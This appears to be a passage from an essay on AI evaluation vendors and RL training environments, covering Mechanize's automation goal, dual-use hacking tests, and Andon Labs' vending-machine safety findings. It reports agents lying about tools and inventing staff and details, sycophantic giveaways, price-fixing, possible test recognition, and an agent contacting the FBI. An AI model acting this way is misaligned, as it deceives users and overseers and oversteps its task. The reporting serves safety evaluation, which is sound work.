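Selling training that targets models' weaknesses makes AI more capable, as intended, so critics who think AI is advancing faster than the means of controlling it have reason to object even when the benchmarks are fair. Vendors also sell many of the same datasets to several buyers, which can spread abilities to labs that are behind.

Mechanize states the goal most openly. In its 2025 founding announcement, the company said it would build simulated work environments, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". It said the shortcomings of current models kept most of the value of automation out of reach. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu, by then a founder of Mechanize, as wanting to achieve a fully automated economy "as fast as possible".

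*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the announcement drew heavy criticism online. The economic objection is that most people live on their wages, and a company that automates work as quickly as possible gives governments less time to find another way to support them. Automation could also make goods and services much cheaper, but that wouldn't guarantee an income to the people it replaced.

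Besiroglu and three colleagues left Epoch, whose mission is to help the public understand AI, to start Mechanize, which helps labs improve it. Sevilla wrote that Epoch doesn't aim to incubate companies and might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there. Skill at measuring what models can't do evidently has commercial value, and a further concern is that any research group that publishes such measurements may be helping vendors find their next product.

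It is hard to say how much vendors speed up AI progress. Labs already build many environments themselves and would build more if the vendors disappeared. That would take time and money, particularly in professions the labs know little about, so vendors probably speed up progress in fields such as law and finance. Mechanize's aim also goes far beyond its current business, which is mostly software engineering.

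Tests of dangerous abilities pose a more specific risk, because labs can also use them to train those abilities. Suppose a task asks a model to break into a simulated company network, and a program checks whether it has copied a protected file. A lab can use the task to find out whether it needs to restrict a model. It can also use the same task and program for RL training, which would reward successful break-ins. The vendor may never learn which use the lab chose.

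A test set is usually much smaller than a training set, but that offers limited protection. In Mercor's first training run, which used GLM 4.6, 874 tasks were enough to nearly double the model's pass rate on professional work. The danger is greater if the vendor also supplies a task generator, because the lab can then make as many tasks as it wants.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by running the test on its own computers and giving the lab only an overall score. RL needs a score for each attempt, so one total for hundreds of attempts is little use for training. But the lab's safety researchers also get less information, and they may need the full records to understand how the model broke in and what would have stopped it.

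### Finding and repairing unsafe behaviour

The methods that vendors use to find weak spreadsheet work can also find lying or recklessness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes what staff saw when models ran vending businesses in real offices. An agent using GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When one of Andon's founders questioned it, the agent made up a name and inputs for the tool. It never admitted the lie, even after he mentioned a possible shutdown.

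An agent using the smaller gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team of four named people. Another, using Claude 4 Sonnet, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 while praising his commitment to the business. Andon attributes much of this behavior to models' tendency to try to please people. A conventional exam would probably have missed these failures, because they developed through conversations with customers who wanted something from the agents.

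A lab could turn such an incident into a training environment. The grader would check the agent's claims against its tools and records and give invented claims a low score. The lab would need to hold out some situations for testing, since a model might learn to be honest only about shopping carts. The current Vending-Bench would be a poor choice for this training because lying to suppliers can raise the score.

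Models show signs of improvement from one version to the next, but the cause is uncertain. In Andon's competitive simulation, for example, Opus 5.5 rejected the price-fixing that Opus 5 had readily tried. Anthropic may have trained the later model against such behaviour, or Opus 5.5 may have been better at recognising a test. Andon's results can't show which explanation is correct, and users could rely on the improvement only if it came from training against the behaviour.

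Commercial work can also give an evaluator access that outsiders lack. Anthropic, one of Andon's first customers, later let Andon put a vending machine in its office. According to Latent Space, Andon was the only outside evaluator with its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Andon's tests had found increasingly aggressive behaviour, so the arrangement made an unflattering result public.

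Early access can come with restrictions. In 2025, Epoch was considering testing models before release but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. It later had early access to GPT-5.4 and published the results, including the comparison between the problems OpenAI had seen and those it hadn't. This shows that an evaluator can have early access and still publish critical results, although a lab can still choose whom to invite next time.

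Alarming results also bring an evaluation firm publicity, which gives it a reason to build environments in which models behave strangely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages to the FBI became Andon's best-known story, although the simulation had given the model no way to close its business. Andon described that limitation, so people could judge the story with it in mind. A stronger test would have repeated the run with that option added and counted how often the model still reported a crime.
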